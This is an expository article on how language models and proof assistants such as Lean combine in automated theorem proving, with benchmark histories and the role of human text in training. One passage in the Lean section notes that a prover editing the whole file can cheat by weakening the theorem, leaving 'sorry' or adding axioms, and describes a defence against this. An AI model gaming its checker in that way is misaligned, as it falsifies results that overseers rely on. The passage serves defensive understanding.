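# Natural-language reasoning inside formal proof-search pipelines

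## Formal proofs, neural provers and what counts as world knowledge

Automated theorem proving is the search for mathematical proofs by computer. Today, a language model usually writes candidate proofs, and a proof assistant accepts or rejects them. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, for stating theorems and checking every line of their proofs. A formal proof is written in the language of a proof assistant. Mathematicians usually publish informal proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical English and not checked by a program.

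Many provers (the AI systems that produce the candidate proofs) work in both English and formal code. Some draft an informal proof first, some have a general chat model break the theorem into smaller statements, and some write pages of English before the first line of code. What they learned from human text can enter the proof through this English, though little of it is visible in the finished file. Experiments can partly answer how much of a prover's strength comes from that source, but the answer also depends on what one counts as world knowledge.

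### A theorem in Lean

Here is a complete Lean theorem about any two real numbers:

```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  linarith
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the statement. The word `by` introduces the tactics, which are commands that change the state of the proof. The initial state consists of two real numbers, `a` and `b`, and one goal, the inequality. The `have` step states an intermediate fact, names it `h`, and proves it by citing `sq_nonneg`, a lemma that squares are never negative from mathlib, the large library maintained by Lean's users. This adds `h` to the known facts and leaves the goal unchanged. The tactic `linarith`, which does linear arithmetic, multiplies out the square to get a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, derives the inequality from it, and closes the goal.

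If the author suspects that `h` will help but has not proved it yet, she can write `sorry` in place of `sq_nonneg (a - b)`. Lean then issues a warning but treats `h` as proved, so `linarith` can finish. The result is a formal sketch, with the main steps in place and one subgoal still open. Several of the strongest proving methods write sketches like this and then prove the remaining subgoals one at a time.

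Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs in them. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *From Solvers to Research*, that these bugs do not compromise the result, because each tactic only helps to build a fully explicit derivation, which a small component called the kernel checks against the rules of Lean's logic. If the kernel accepts the derivation, the exact statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. The kernel does not check whether the statement captures the intended problem.

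An AI system that can edit the whole file can easily cheat by weakening the theorem, leaving a `sorry`, or adding a convenient axiom. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical defence in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. They freeze the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so the prover can change only the proof. A separate program then recompiles the file and rejects it if it contains a `sorry` or depends on an axiom outside a fixed list.

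### Step by step, or the whole proof at once

The older form of neural prover works one tactic at a time. The model reads the current proof state as text and proposes several tactics, which Lean runs. The prover drops those that fail, and the model proposes more tactics from the new states that the others produce. This creates a tree, so the prover needs a rule for choosing which branch to extend. Best-first search extends the state that looks most promising, often judged by the probability the model gave to the tactics leading to it. Each additional tactic lowers that probability, which puts long proofs at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues mention a system, BFS-Prover, that corrects for length to reduce this bias against deeper branches. Other provers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, train a second estimate of how likely a state is to lead to a proof and use it in Monte Carlo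 tree search, a method also used by Go programs. The search ends when a branch has no goals left.

GPT-f (2020) was an early prover of this sort. It wrote proofs in Metamath, a more austere proof language than Lean. The maintainers of the main Metamath library accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

A whole-proof prover reads the statement and writes the entire script at once. If Lean rejects the script, the prover samples another or uses the error messages to repair the first. Unlike a step-by-step prover, it doesn't see the updated proof state after every tactic. It does have to settle on an overall plan, which it can naturally work out in English before writing the code. Jiang and colleagues warn against saying that one approach replaced the other, and many systems do mix them. In EasyProver, by Ganguly and colleagues, a chat model launches copies of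 itself on separate lemmas, reads their results and decides which line to pursue. This resembles a tree search in which a language model's judgement replaces the scoring rule.

### What pass@k measures

A language model samples its output at random, so the same prover may fail on a theorem once and succeed the next time. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled proofs passes the checker. If each sample for a given theorem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

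pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a prover has a 1% chance of proving a theorem with each sample, its chance of finding a proof is about 28% with 32 samples and above 99.9% with 1,024. If the chance per sample is 0.01%, 1,024 samples give about a 10% chance and 8,192 give about 56%. Because a checker tests every sample, nobody has to read the failures, and extra samples take only computing time.

A benchmark score is the average of that expression over problems with very different values of p, and in practice it rises slowly with more samples. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scores 82.4% at the smallest sample budget and only 88.9% with 8,192 samples. If p were the same on every problem, the score at the larger budget would be practically 100%. On most of the problems still unsolved, p must be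 close to zero, so more samples from the same model hardly help. Solving them requires a higher p, and informal drafts, English plans and smaller subgoals are all attempts to raise it.

Budgets are also hard to compare between step-by-step and whole-proof systems. For InternLM2.5-StepProver, a step-by-step system that scores 65.9% on miniF2F, Jiang and colleagues list 256 passes with 32 states and 600 expansions, a budget with no obvious equivalent in whole proofs. The number k loses most of its meaning for agents that call Lean as a tool. In a January 2026 thread on the Lean community's chat forum, whose participants included Xue and Zhu (2026), one contributor pointed out that a model that compiles, receives the error and tries again has no well-defined number of attempts.

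### Two benchmarks, both nearly used up

miniF2F contains 488 formal statements, 244 for validation and 244 for testing. Most come from high-school competitions, from the American AMC and AIME up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The history in Jiang and colleagues begins at 29.2% of the test problems in September 2021, with eight attempts per problem. The best prover of May 2022 reached 41.0% and BFS-Prover about 73% in February 2025. Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, then solved 243 of the 244. By 2026 Ganguly and colleagues could list a system at 100%, Goedel-Architect, in a configuration that used natural-language guidance.

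*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee et al., 2024) is harder. Its problems are hand-translated from the William Lowell Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, in which the median score is typically zero out of 120. The Lean version now has 672 problems, and roughly 60% of them ask for an answer as well as a proof. Including the answer in the theorem can give away the hardest part, so the benchmark keeps it separate. A prover can be given the answer and asked only for the proof, or asked for both.

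When Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark on the Lean forum in July 2024, all the methods he and his co-authors had tried had together solved 1 of 640 Lean problems. In December 2025, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) claimed that the company's prover had solved 637 of 672, against a previous best of 462 of 660. The company reported 668 two weeks later, and its *Aleph prover* (2026) reports all 672 solved as of 25 August 2026.

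Secondhand records of the official leaderboard support this. A note in *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four systems, including Aleph, that solved all 672 problems with the answers supplied, and a fifth, Midas Prover, that solved all 672 without them. Ganguly and colleagues, who consulted the leaderboard in October 2026, also report 100% on both tracks. PutnamBench went from almost entirely unsolved to fully solved in about two years. It can still distinguish between cheaper systems. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), a free model that uses 6 billion parameters at a time, solves 587 problems.

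Two of these results bear on the role of human text. EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems with Anthropic's Fable 5, a general chat model, without fine-tuning it on Lean or training a separate search component. The mathematics in those proofs was therefore either already in the model or worked out during the run with help from the library and Lean's replies. Ganguly and colleagues did not run the same model without sub-agents, so this result does not show how much the sub-agents added.

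Aleph achieved its perfect score using both the formal statements and the original English problems. In 28 cases it found that the Lean statement did not match the English and proposed a correction. The company's staff checked each correction by hand, and all 28 entered the official dataset. Each problem cost an average of $74 and took an average of 2,538 calls to Lean, with one problem taking 37,061 calls, so readers would learn very little from a pass@1 label on such a run.

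### Three kinds of world knowledge

World knowledge here means whatever a prover has learned from human text beyond axioms, definitions and the checker's verdicts. The term is deliberately broad and covers mathematical know-how, remembered solutions, and facts outside mathematics.

Mathematical know-how is the sense of what to try. Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition asks for a proof that every product ab of two integers greater than 1 has the form xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive. The PutnamBench site prints a short Lean proof by GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model of 2024. The proof's only idea is to set x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and standard tactics then complete it. A person might find these values by trying z = 1 and seeing that the expression factors as (x + 1)(y + 1). The idea of trying z = 1 doesn't come from Lean's axioms, but it would occur to anyone who has read many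 solutions to competition problems. The same is true of the square (a − b)² in the theorem above.

A neural prover can acquire human know-how without any training on English, and some provers have had none. Ganguly and colleagues note that neural provers have learned mostly from pairs of proof states and tactics, which researchers extract from existing formal developments such as mathlib. People wrote those proofs, so a model that imitates them picks up their habits.

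A remembered solution is a more specific kind of knowledge, because the model has already seen the problem, or a close relative, together with its answer. GPT-4o may well have recalled the three values for B1 from a published solution, and the proof would look the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of their problems, and they have withheld their own proofs to keep it that way. But English solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find, and a prover that can translate from English into Lean can use them. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that their model had seen informal solutions, because its training cutoff is not public. The proofs would still be correct, but a high score would be weaker evidence of an ability to solve new problems. One way to look for this effect is to alter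 the problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* introduces a variant of the miniF2F test set with changed statements, numbers and variables, so that a memorised answer no longer fits as it stands.

Facts outside mathematics, of the kind found in an encyclopedia, matter mostly when someone turns an English problem into a formal one. For example, a programming exercise might ask for the number of days between two dates. Whoever states its correctness in Lean has to supply the rule that makes 2000 a leap year but not 1900. Once the rule is in the statement, a prover can work on it without any training on calendars. Ganguly and colleagues use an AI agent to do this kind of translation for thousands of programming problems. A general chat model also contains many facts that are irrelevant to any theorem it is given, such as facts about chemistry or how people respond to flattery.

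### In the weights or in the proof

A prover's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, can hold far more knowledge than any one proof uses. If a chat model wrote the three-line proof above, the file would contain one lemma and one tactic, and nothing the model had learned about medicine. Reading formal proofs is therefore a poor way to find out what a prover has learned. Proofs are also weak evidence of where the knowledge they use came from. For example, the proof shows the values chosen for B1 but not their origin. A reasoning trace, the English that a model writes before or between pieces of code, usually shows more than the proof does, but it may not show everything.

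Researchers can measure how much a piece of knowledge contributes to a prover's score by comparing provers with and without it, or with and without the step that brings it in. To find out what knowledge the weights contain, they have to test the model on unrelated tasks. For example, an experiment might find that English drafts add nothing to a prover's score, but the prover could still be able to explain how to culture a bacterium.

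This difference matters for a proposal in AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods that would let people accept what an AI system produces without trusting the system. They combine three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
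- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or failing that a bound on the probability of harm, that the system or its output meets the specification relative to the world model.

In one of their examples, automated medical research, the specification might limit how harmful to health a newly identified molecule may be. The world model would have to describe what molecules do in the body, and the verifier would have to show that a proposed molecule stays within the limit.

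The world model in this scheme is explicit, ideally open to inspection, and separate from the world knowledge in a prover's weights. The guarantee can be no better than that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, that bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. But the guarantee does not depend on where the output came from. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers built the central AI system, which may remain impossible to interpret.

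Some of the authors think that progress in automated theorem proving could make the necessary proofs much easier to obtain. They add that a prover could be very powerful without having dangerous capabilities.

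## Provers that work without natural language

Provers that output only tactics or other formal code can help show what English contributes to a prover. They can still depend on human writing through the text they were trained on, the lemma libraries they cite or the problems they practised on. These systems range from one that starts with a page of axioms to one that starts with a general language model, and the strong ones all depend heavily on human text.

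### A proposal to train on formal strings

*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, proposes a prover trained without human proofs. People would give it ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and add symbols for common concepts, with definitions that lead back to the axioms. For example, they would define a gradient in terms of limits, and limits in terms of epsilon and delta. The model would then generate random well-formed strings of these symbols and try to prove or disprove them. With luck, it would learn theorems and rules of thumb that help with many other statements.

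The aim is to get help with the theory of AI. Computer programs are mathematical objects, so the vocabulary could include them. Researchers could then ask for short programs that solve a toy problem and satisfy many short theorems. The post argues that asking such questions should be safe, because the model would have little information about human psychology, quantum physics or the processor it runs on. It also warns strongly against running the resulting programs with large amounts of computing power, and recommends that people read them instead.

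The post reports no experiment, and the plan has two difficulties. Most random statements are false or trivial, so the model would rarely get a useful proof to learn from. There are also infinitely many true statements, most of them uninteresting. The post suggests ignoring theorems that a copy of the model with a tenth of the parameters could prove, but that only removes the easy ones, and a hard theorem can still be pointless.

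### Minimo

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, ran into both difficulties with a small working system called Minimo. It starts with a randomly initialised network of about 8.45 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, and the axioms of one area of mathematics. The researchers tried propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The arithmetic axioms define zero, the successor function (which adds one), addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. Minimo gets no human proofs, no problems and no English text. It repeats the following loop five times:

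1. The network writes 200 conjectures. An untrained network would normally produce gibberish, so a program works out at each point which symbols could still lead to a well-formed statement, and the network chooses among those.
2. Monte Carlo tree search looks for a proof of each conjecture, with a budget of 1,000 expansions. The proof language, Peano, lists every legal step in a given state. The same network guides the search.
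3. The system extracts training examples from the searches, including those that failed.
4. The network trains on these examples, and the loop starts again.

The third step makes use of failed searches. At first, the search proves only about 10–20% of the conjectures, but a failed search often proves something else along the way. For example, a search for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may well derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats the steps that led there as a successful proof of the new statement, a technique known in reinforcement learning as hindsight relabelling. A single search can produce hundreds of new true statements this way.

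These examples also teach the network what a hard conjecture looks like. Minimo measures difficulty by the probability the current network gives the proof. If the steps have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the measure is log p₁ + … + log pₙ, and a lower value means a harder theorem. The system labels the least likely 10% of proofs "hard", the most likely half "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network learns to write a conjecture to match a label, so in later rounds Minimo can prompt it for hard ones. When Poesia and colleagues switched off relabelling, the conjectures became easy and stayed easy. In arithmetic, the most common conclusion was often 0 = 0, preceded by a few unnecessary assumptions.

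With relabelling, the conjectures got harder. In group theory, the average proof length grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9.

Poesia and colleagues also tested Minimo on human-written theorems that it had not trained on. One set contained basic laws of logic from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*, such as the rule that if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A. This set has 35 theorems according to the paper's main text, but the appendix lists only 30. The other set consisted of 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. The researchers picked levels that need only the axioms and no earlier lemmas. The easiest requires a proof that xy + z equals itself.

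The success rate on both sets rose steadily with training. Four of the laws of logic were proved only by the final version, as was the arithmetic theorem succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), where succ is the successor function. Its proof requires induction on m rather than n, followed by a series of rewrites. Minimo's proof of the inductive case takes 12 steps, and the researchers' own takes 7.

Choosing which variable to use for induction takes mathematical know-how, and the network learned to do it without human proofs or other human text. The researchers did provide some guidance by marking most of the axioms for use either forwards from known facts or backwards from the goal. Still, the result is strong evidence that a prover can learn some proof strategy from axioms alone.

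Minimo is much weaker evidence that a prover could get far without natural language. It can't save a theorem and use it later as a lemma, so every proof starts again from the axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. Its hard conjectures are therefore mostly long ones. In the last round of group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², where e is the identity element, then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). This is true but mathematically uninteresting. If Minimo did save its theorems, Peano's list of legal steps would become too long to handle as the library grew. Poesia and colleagues point out that existing methods for picking relevant lemmas either use hand-made rules or learn from human proofs.

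### Self-play with a pretrained model

An older way to avoid pointless theorems was to imitate the ones people write. Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, built a generator that combined steps from existing Metamath proofs into new, entirely formal theorems, each with a proof. They expected theorems that resembled human ones to be more useful for training. Where human proofs were available, they trained the generator to imitate the steps people take. Where only the statements were available, they trained a second network to tell human theorems from synthetic ones, and rewarded the generator for theorems that looked human. The extra theorems improved the prover.

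*STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) uses a loop more like Minimo's, with Lean and a much larger model. A language model plays two roles. As the conjecturer, it receives a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a harder theorem. As the prover, it tries to prove these conjectures and statements from a fixed dataset called LeanWorkbook. It outputs Lean code in both roles.

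The conjecturer learns from difficult but provable conjectures, which the prover must prove at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. A successful proof must also use the lemma. Another filter removes conjectures whose shortest proof is very short compared with the statement, to avoid the complicated but shallow statements that Minimo also produced.

Human-written problems still guide this process. LeanWorkbook consists of problems translated from natural language into Lean, many of them inequalities. In early experiments the conjectures drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorems included number theory. Dong and Ma attributed this partly to the dataset, and corrected for it by giving more weight to conjectures similar to the LeanWorkbook statements that the prover had not yet solved. This brought the range of topics closer to that of the human-written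 problems.

STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best, 13.1%, came from expert iteration, in which a prover repeatedly trains on its own correct proofs but doesn't invent new statements. On miniF2F, STP scored 65.0% with 3,200 samples per problem. It solved 8 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench.

But unlike Minimo, which started from a random network, STP started from an existing Lean prover. Dong and Ma identify it in the model's published description as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning on formal proofs. The company DeepSeek had built that prover on DeepSeekMath-Base, an earlier language model for mathematics, so STP inherited whatever these models had learned.

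In *STP model Lean*, Dong and Ma compare the starting model with the version of STP then available. With 3,200 samples, the starting model scored 53.3% on miniF2F and STP scored 61.7%. Self-play therefore produced a clear gain of about eight points in a model that could already prove more than half the problems. The comparison does not show how the same loop would do from a random start.

### When self-play keeps growing

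Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask under what conditions this kind of loop would keep producing new theorems. They picture all theorems as points in an infinite graph. An edge connects two theorems x and y if every prover in some class has nearly the same chance of proving both:

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε for every prover f in the class,

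where succ(x, f) is the probability that f produces a correct proof of x. In the simplest version, the conjecturer takes a theorem from the current training set and moves to one of its neighbours at random. The prover trains on the result, and the process repeats.

Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can reliably prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided the graph is well connected. For the simplest conjecturer, this means that some constant κ > 0 satisfies

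κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

for every finite set of theorems A. Here |∂A| is the number of edges that lead out of A, and deg(A) is the sum, over the theorems in A, of the number of edges at each. In other words, however large the set of known theorems becomes, a fixed share of its connections must still lead to new ones.

For example, if the theorems form an infinite line, each connected to the one before and the one after, a stretch A of n theorems has deg(A) = 2n but only two edges leading out, so no fixed κ works for every n. The prover can add at most one theorem at each end per round. If the theorems instead form an infinite tree with three edges at each theorem, a connected set A of n theorems has deg(A) = 3n and n + 2 edges leading out, so κ = 3 is enough. Each round can then add new theorems in proportion to those already known, which gives exponential growth.

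The proof also assumes that the prover generalises well to theorems like those it trained on, that its training error is small enough, and that the conjecturer can efficiently find the neighbours of any theorem. Chen and Li do not show that Lean's theorems satisfy the connectivity condition. The condition is also hard to judge in the abstract, because the edges depend on which provers are in the class. If the class is pretrained language models, one example they mention, then which theorems count as neighbours depends partly on what the models learned from human text.

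Exponential growth also does not rule out the failure seen in Minimo. A prover could learn to prove a huge number of arithmetic statements, each slightly more complicated than the last, and nothing else. Chen and Li therefore suggest a second measure, which counts all theorems within a fixed number of steps of something the prover can already prove. A prover that knows theorems in several areas scores higher than one that knows the same number in a single cluster. Chen and Li design a conjecturer that favours this variety, using only the structure of the graph. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it is unclear how well their method would replace human judgement about which theorems matter.

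### Tactics from models that have read mathematics

Most step-by-step provers take problems written by people and search only for proofs. They output a series of tactics with no explanation in between. NanoProof (Kripner and Straka, 2026) is a useful example because its training data and code are public. When a tactic splits a goal into several independent parts, such as the base case and inductive step of an induction, NanoProof searches for a proof of each part separately. The whole proof is complete only when every part is proved.

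Kripner and Straka describe NanoProof as trained from scratch, meaning that they did not start from anyone else's pretrained model. They first trained the network on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about mathematics and code, then fine-tuned it on about 258,000 proof steps from mathlib. Finally, it practised on 96,967 Lean statements that earlier researchers had produced by autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into formal statements. In the first two stages, the network learned directly from human writing.

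NanoProof scores 50.8% on miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. Kripner and Straka tried training on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub between the general text and the mathlib proofs, but saw no improvement. They did not try leaving out the 10 billion tokens of general text, so the contribution of that text is unknown.

HyperTree Proof Search, the 2022 system by Lample and colleagues that reached 41.0% on miniF2F, also splits goals and searches the parts separately. NanoProof exceeds that score, and Kripner and Straka estimate that it uses roughly 90 times less computation. They also note that Lample and colleagues released neither runnable code nor the training data, so outsiders cannot examine what HyperTree Proof Search learned from.

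BFS-Prover uses a simpler search, which doesn't split goals, and a model trained on much more text. It scores about 73% on miniF2F using tactics generated by a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's general language model. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining such a base model takes about a thousand times as much computation as their whole project, and the reported compute figures leave this out. They add that the pretraining text is undisclosed, so nobody can check whether it contains the benchmark's problems.

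The larger version of its successor, BFS-Prover-V2, reaches 86.1% alone and 95.1% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model, as planner. This nine-point gain is an early indication of how much a general model can add even to a strong tactic prover.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the strongest of these tactic provers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without any human games, whereas AlphaProof began with a great deal of human text.

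AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They call this training an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs. They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from mathlib. AlphaProof started to learn from its own attempts only after this fine-tuning.

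AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, and mathematics has no starting position, like the one in chess, from which all the others follow. A specially trained version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from natural language into about 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Translation errors did little harm to the training, because AlphaProof could still practise on a statement that no longer matched the original problem. However, the mathematics it practised was still mostly the kind that people set as problems.

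AlphaProof scores 96.3% on a corrected version of miniF2F and 27.9% on a held-out part of PutnamBench when given two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. For harder problems, it can generate many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on those before trying the original again. This raises the scores to 99.6% and 56.1%, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

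At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, which experts had translated into Lean by hand. The finished proofs contain only Lean, but four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof did not come up with the answers itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general chat model, suggested hundreds of candidates, which included the correct answer in every case. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest.

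AlphaProof also relied on the full mathlib library, which its team extended with about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics for common manipulations, partly to support olympiad-style problems. Minimo had no comparable library. If AlphaProof can close a goal by citing a lemma from its library, it doesn't have to rediscover the argument, even if the network never learned it.

The table shows where human text enters four of these systems.

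| System | General text | Formal proofs to imitate | Practice problems | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | None | None | Its own conjectures | Not tested |
| NanoProof | 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code | About 258,000 steps from mathlib | 96,967 translated statements | 50.8% |
| STP | Whatever DeepSeekMath-Base had learned | DeepSeek's set of formal proofs | LeanWorkbook and its own conjectures | 65.0% |
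| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | About 300,000 steps from mathlib | About 80 million translated statements | 96.3–99.6% |

The table doesn't show how much the general text in the second column contributed to the results in the last. AlphaProof was trained on 30 times as much general text as NanoProof, but it also had more than 800 times as many practice problems and used over 10,000 times as much computation. Any of these could account for much of the gap. Isolating the effect of the text would require training the same system with and without it, which neither team reports doing. The effect of writing English during the proof is easier to measure because some provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, can work with or without written reasoning.

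## Drafting a proof in English and turning it into a formal sketch

One way to use English in a formal prover is to write an ordinary proof and then translate it. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential method of this kind, usually called DSP. Formal proofs were scarce at the time, and the largest collection, in Isabelle, was under 0.6 gigabytes. Informal mathematics was plentiful, and language models had learned to imitate it, but their proofs often contained errors that no program could find. DSP uses these unreliable proofs as a starting point for formal ones, which Isabelle can check.

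### The three stages

DSP starts with the same problem in English and in Isabelle's language.

1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an informal proof. The researchers used one human solution per problem in some experiments. In others they used 100 drafts per problem from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, or from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text.
2. **Sketch.** Codex translates the draft into a formal sketch. Its prompt contains three worked examples, followed by the new problem and its draft. Each example shows a problem in English, an informal proof, the formal statement and a finished sketch. The researchers prepared 20 examples by hand, half in algebra and half in number theory, and drew three at random each time. If the name of a problem revealed its subject, they drew only from that subject. Codex had no other training for the task.
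3. **Prove.** An automated prover tries to fill every gap in the sketch. It runs through 11 standard Isabelle tactics and, if they fail, calls a tool named Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer translates the goal into a simpler logic, passes it to five external theorem provers, and rebuilds any proof they find in Isabelle. This stage involves no language model.

Codex wrote 100 sketches per problem, either 100 translations of the single human draft or one translation of each of the 100 model drafts. DSP solves a problem if the automated prover closes all the gaps in at least one sketch. An incorrect draft can still lead to a useful sketch.

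### How an idea crosses into formal text

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the translation with the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof moves everything to one side and completes the square. Dividing 28a² − 10a by 28 gives a² − (10/28)a, and half of 10/28 is 5/28, so the square to use is (a − 5/28)². The sketch turns each sentence of the informal proof into one or more formal steps, shown here in ordinary notation.

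| Argument in the draft | Steps in the sketch |
|---|---|
| It is enough to show that 28a² − 10a + 1 is never negative | c0: 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 |
| Complete the square | c1: (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² |
| Squares are never negative | c2: 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² |
| Multiply by 28 and simplify | c3 to c5, ending with 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28 |
| 25/28 is less than 1 | c0 follows from c5 |

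The automated prover has to justify each step, but only routine algebra remains. The sketch also contains comments, ignored by Isabelle, that repeat each piece of the draft just before its formal counterpart. If someone deletes every comment, the file is purely formal but still contains the English draft's idea of completing the square. The number 5/28, which appears nowhere in the theorem, is still in c1.

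This sketch appears to be one of the hand-made examples that Codex was supposed to imitate. The inequality may also be easy enough to prove without the hint, because one of the 11 tactics searches for sums of squares.

A problem from the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, shows Codex at work. It asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can never be reduced. Minerva's draft writes out the divisions of Euclid's algorithm:

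21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + 7n + 1

14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1

Codex copied these equations into the sketch, and the automated prover filled the gaps. The hardest gap required ten facts from outside the sketch. The human solution uses the same algorithm but writes (a, b) for the greatest common divisor of a and b. When Codex copied this notation, Isabelle parsed (a, b) as an ordered pair, and the first step became the false claim that two different pairs are equal. No sketch based on the human solution led to a proof, so the wording of a draft can matter as much as its mathematics.

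### What the drafts added

The table gives the main results on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, all of which later systems have solved.

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| DSP with human drafts | 39.3% |
| DSP with drafts by the largest Minerva (540 billion parameters) | 38.9% |
| Human drafts, but no comments in the sketches | 36.5% |
| Sketches without drafts or comments | 34.0% |
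| Human drafts, but Codex writes complete proofs instead of sketches | 30.3% |

The automated prover solved 51 problems by itself. DSP solved 96 with human drafts and 83 without drafts, so 32 of the 45 additional problems didn't require a draft.

Codex can choose the steps of a sketch without a draft mainly because it learned from a great deal of internet text and code. Isabelle's style of proof also makes this easy, because a sketch reads much like a textbook argument with the explanations left out. The prompt also still contained three sketches written by people. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of showing Codex a draft, but not the benefit of everything Codex had learned from human text. A translator without that knowledge couldn't have read the drafts.

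Removing the automated prover, so that Codex had to write out every detail itself, lowered the success rate by nine points, while removing the drafts lowered it by about five.

The quality of the drafts mattered less than one might expect. Drafts from the 62-billion-parameter Minerva worked about as well as those from the largest version, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that the later stages had become the bottleneck. With 200 sketches per problem, the largest Minerva's drafts led to proofs of 209 of the 488 problems in miniF2F, and the human drafts to 203. Variety seems to have helped, since Minerva supplied 100 different drafts for each problem and there was only one human draft.

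### Flawed drafts behind correct proofs

Jiang and colleagues also checked 50 of Minerva's drafts by hand, each from a different problem that DSP had solved. They found that 29 were entirely correct, 16 contained a clear mistake, and 5 were nonsense that only restated the conclusion.

In 13 of these 21 flawed cases, the sketch mostly ignored the draft and the automated prover found the proof by itself. In the other 8, Codex corrected the draft by dropping the wrong steps or stating them properly. For example, one draft tries to prove by induction that 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ when x > −1. It starts from n = 1, although the formal theorem also covers n = 0, and its algebra is wrong. Codex started the induction at 0 and left the whole inductive step to the automated prover, which proved it by citing Bernoulli's inequality, a result in Isabelle's library that is essentially the theorem to be proved.

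A finished formal proof is weak evidence that the draft behind it was right, though the evidence is stronger for problems that need the draft. The automated prover could solve 23 of the 50 problems without a sketch. Of the drafts for the other 27, 21 were correct and 6 had small errors.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the corrections that Codex has some understanding of the mathematics and does more than translate. This fits the result without drafts, in which Codex also adds mathematics of its own.

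### Could the models have remembered the solutions?

Jiang and colleagues argue that their results should not be attributed to memorization. They say Codex couldn't have memorized the exact problems and proofs because its training data dates from before June 2021, when miniF2F was not yet public. For Minerva, they rely on its developers, who looked for memorization and found no evidence that it explained the model's abilities.

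The date of miniF2F's release is good evidence that Codex had not seen the formal statements, but it has little bearing on the English problems, most of which come from other sources. Of the 488 problems, 260 come from MATH, a dataset of competition problems with written solutions, and 160 come from competitions. Jiang and colleagues took the human proofs for the first group from MATH and those for the second from the website of Art of Problem Solving, a public forum for competition mathematics. They wrote informal proofs only for the remaining 68. About 86% of the problems therefore already had an English solution, and some of the problems had been in circulation for decades.

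As with the Putnam problems, a model could use a memorized English solution without having seen a formal one. Minerva could reproduce that solution as a draft, or Codex could turn it directly into a formal sketch.

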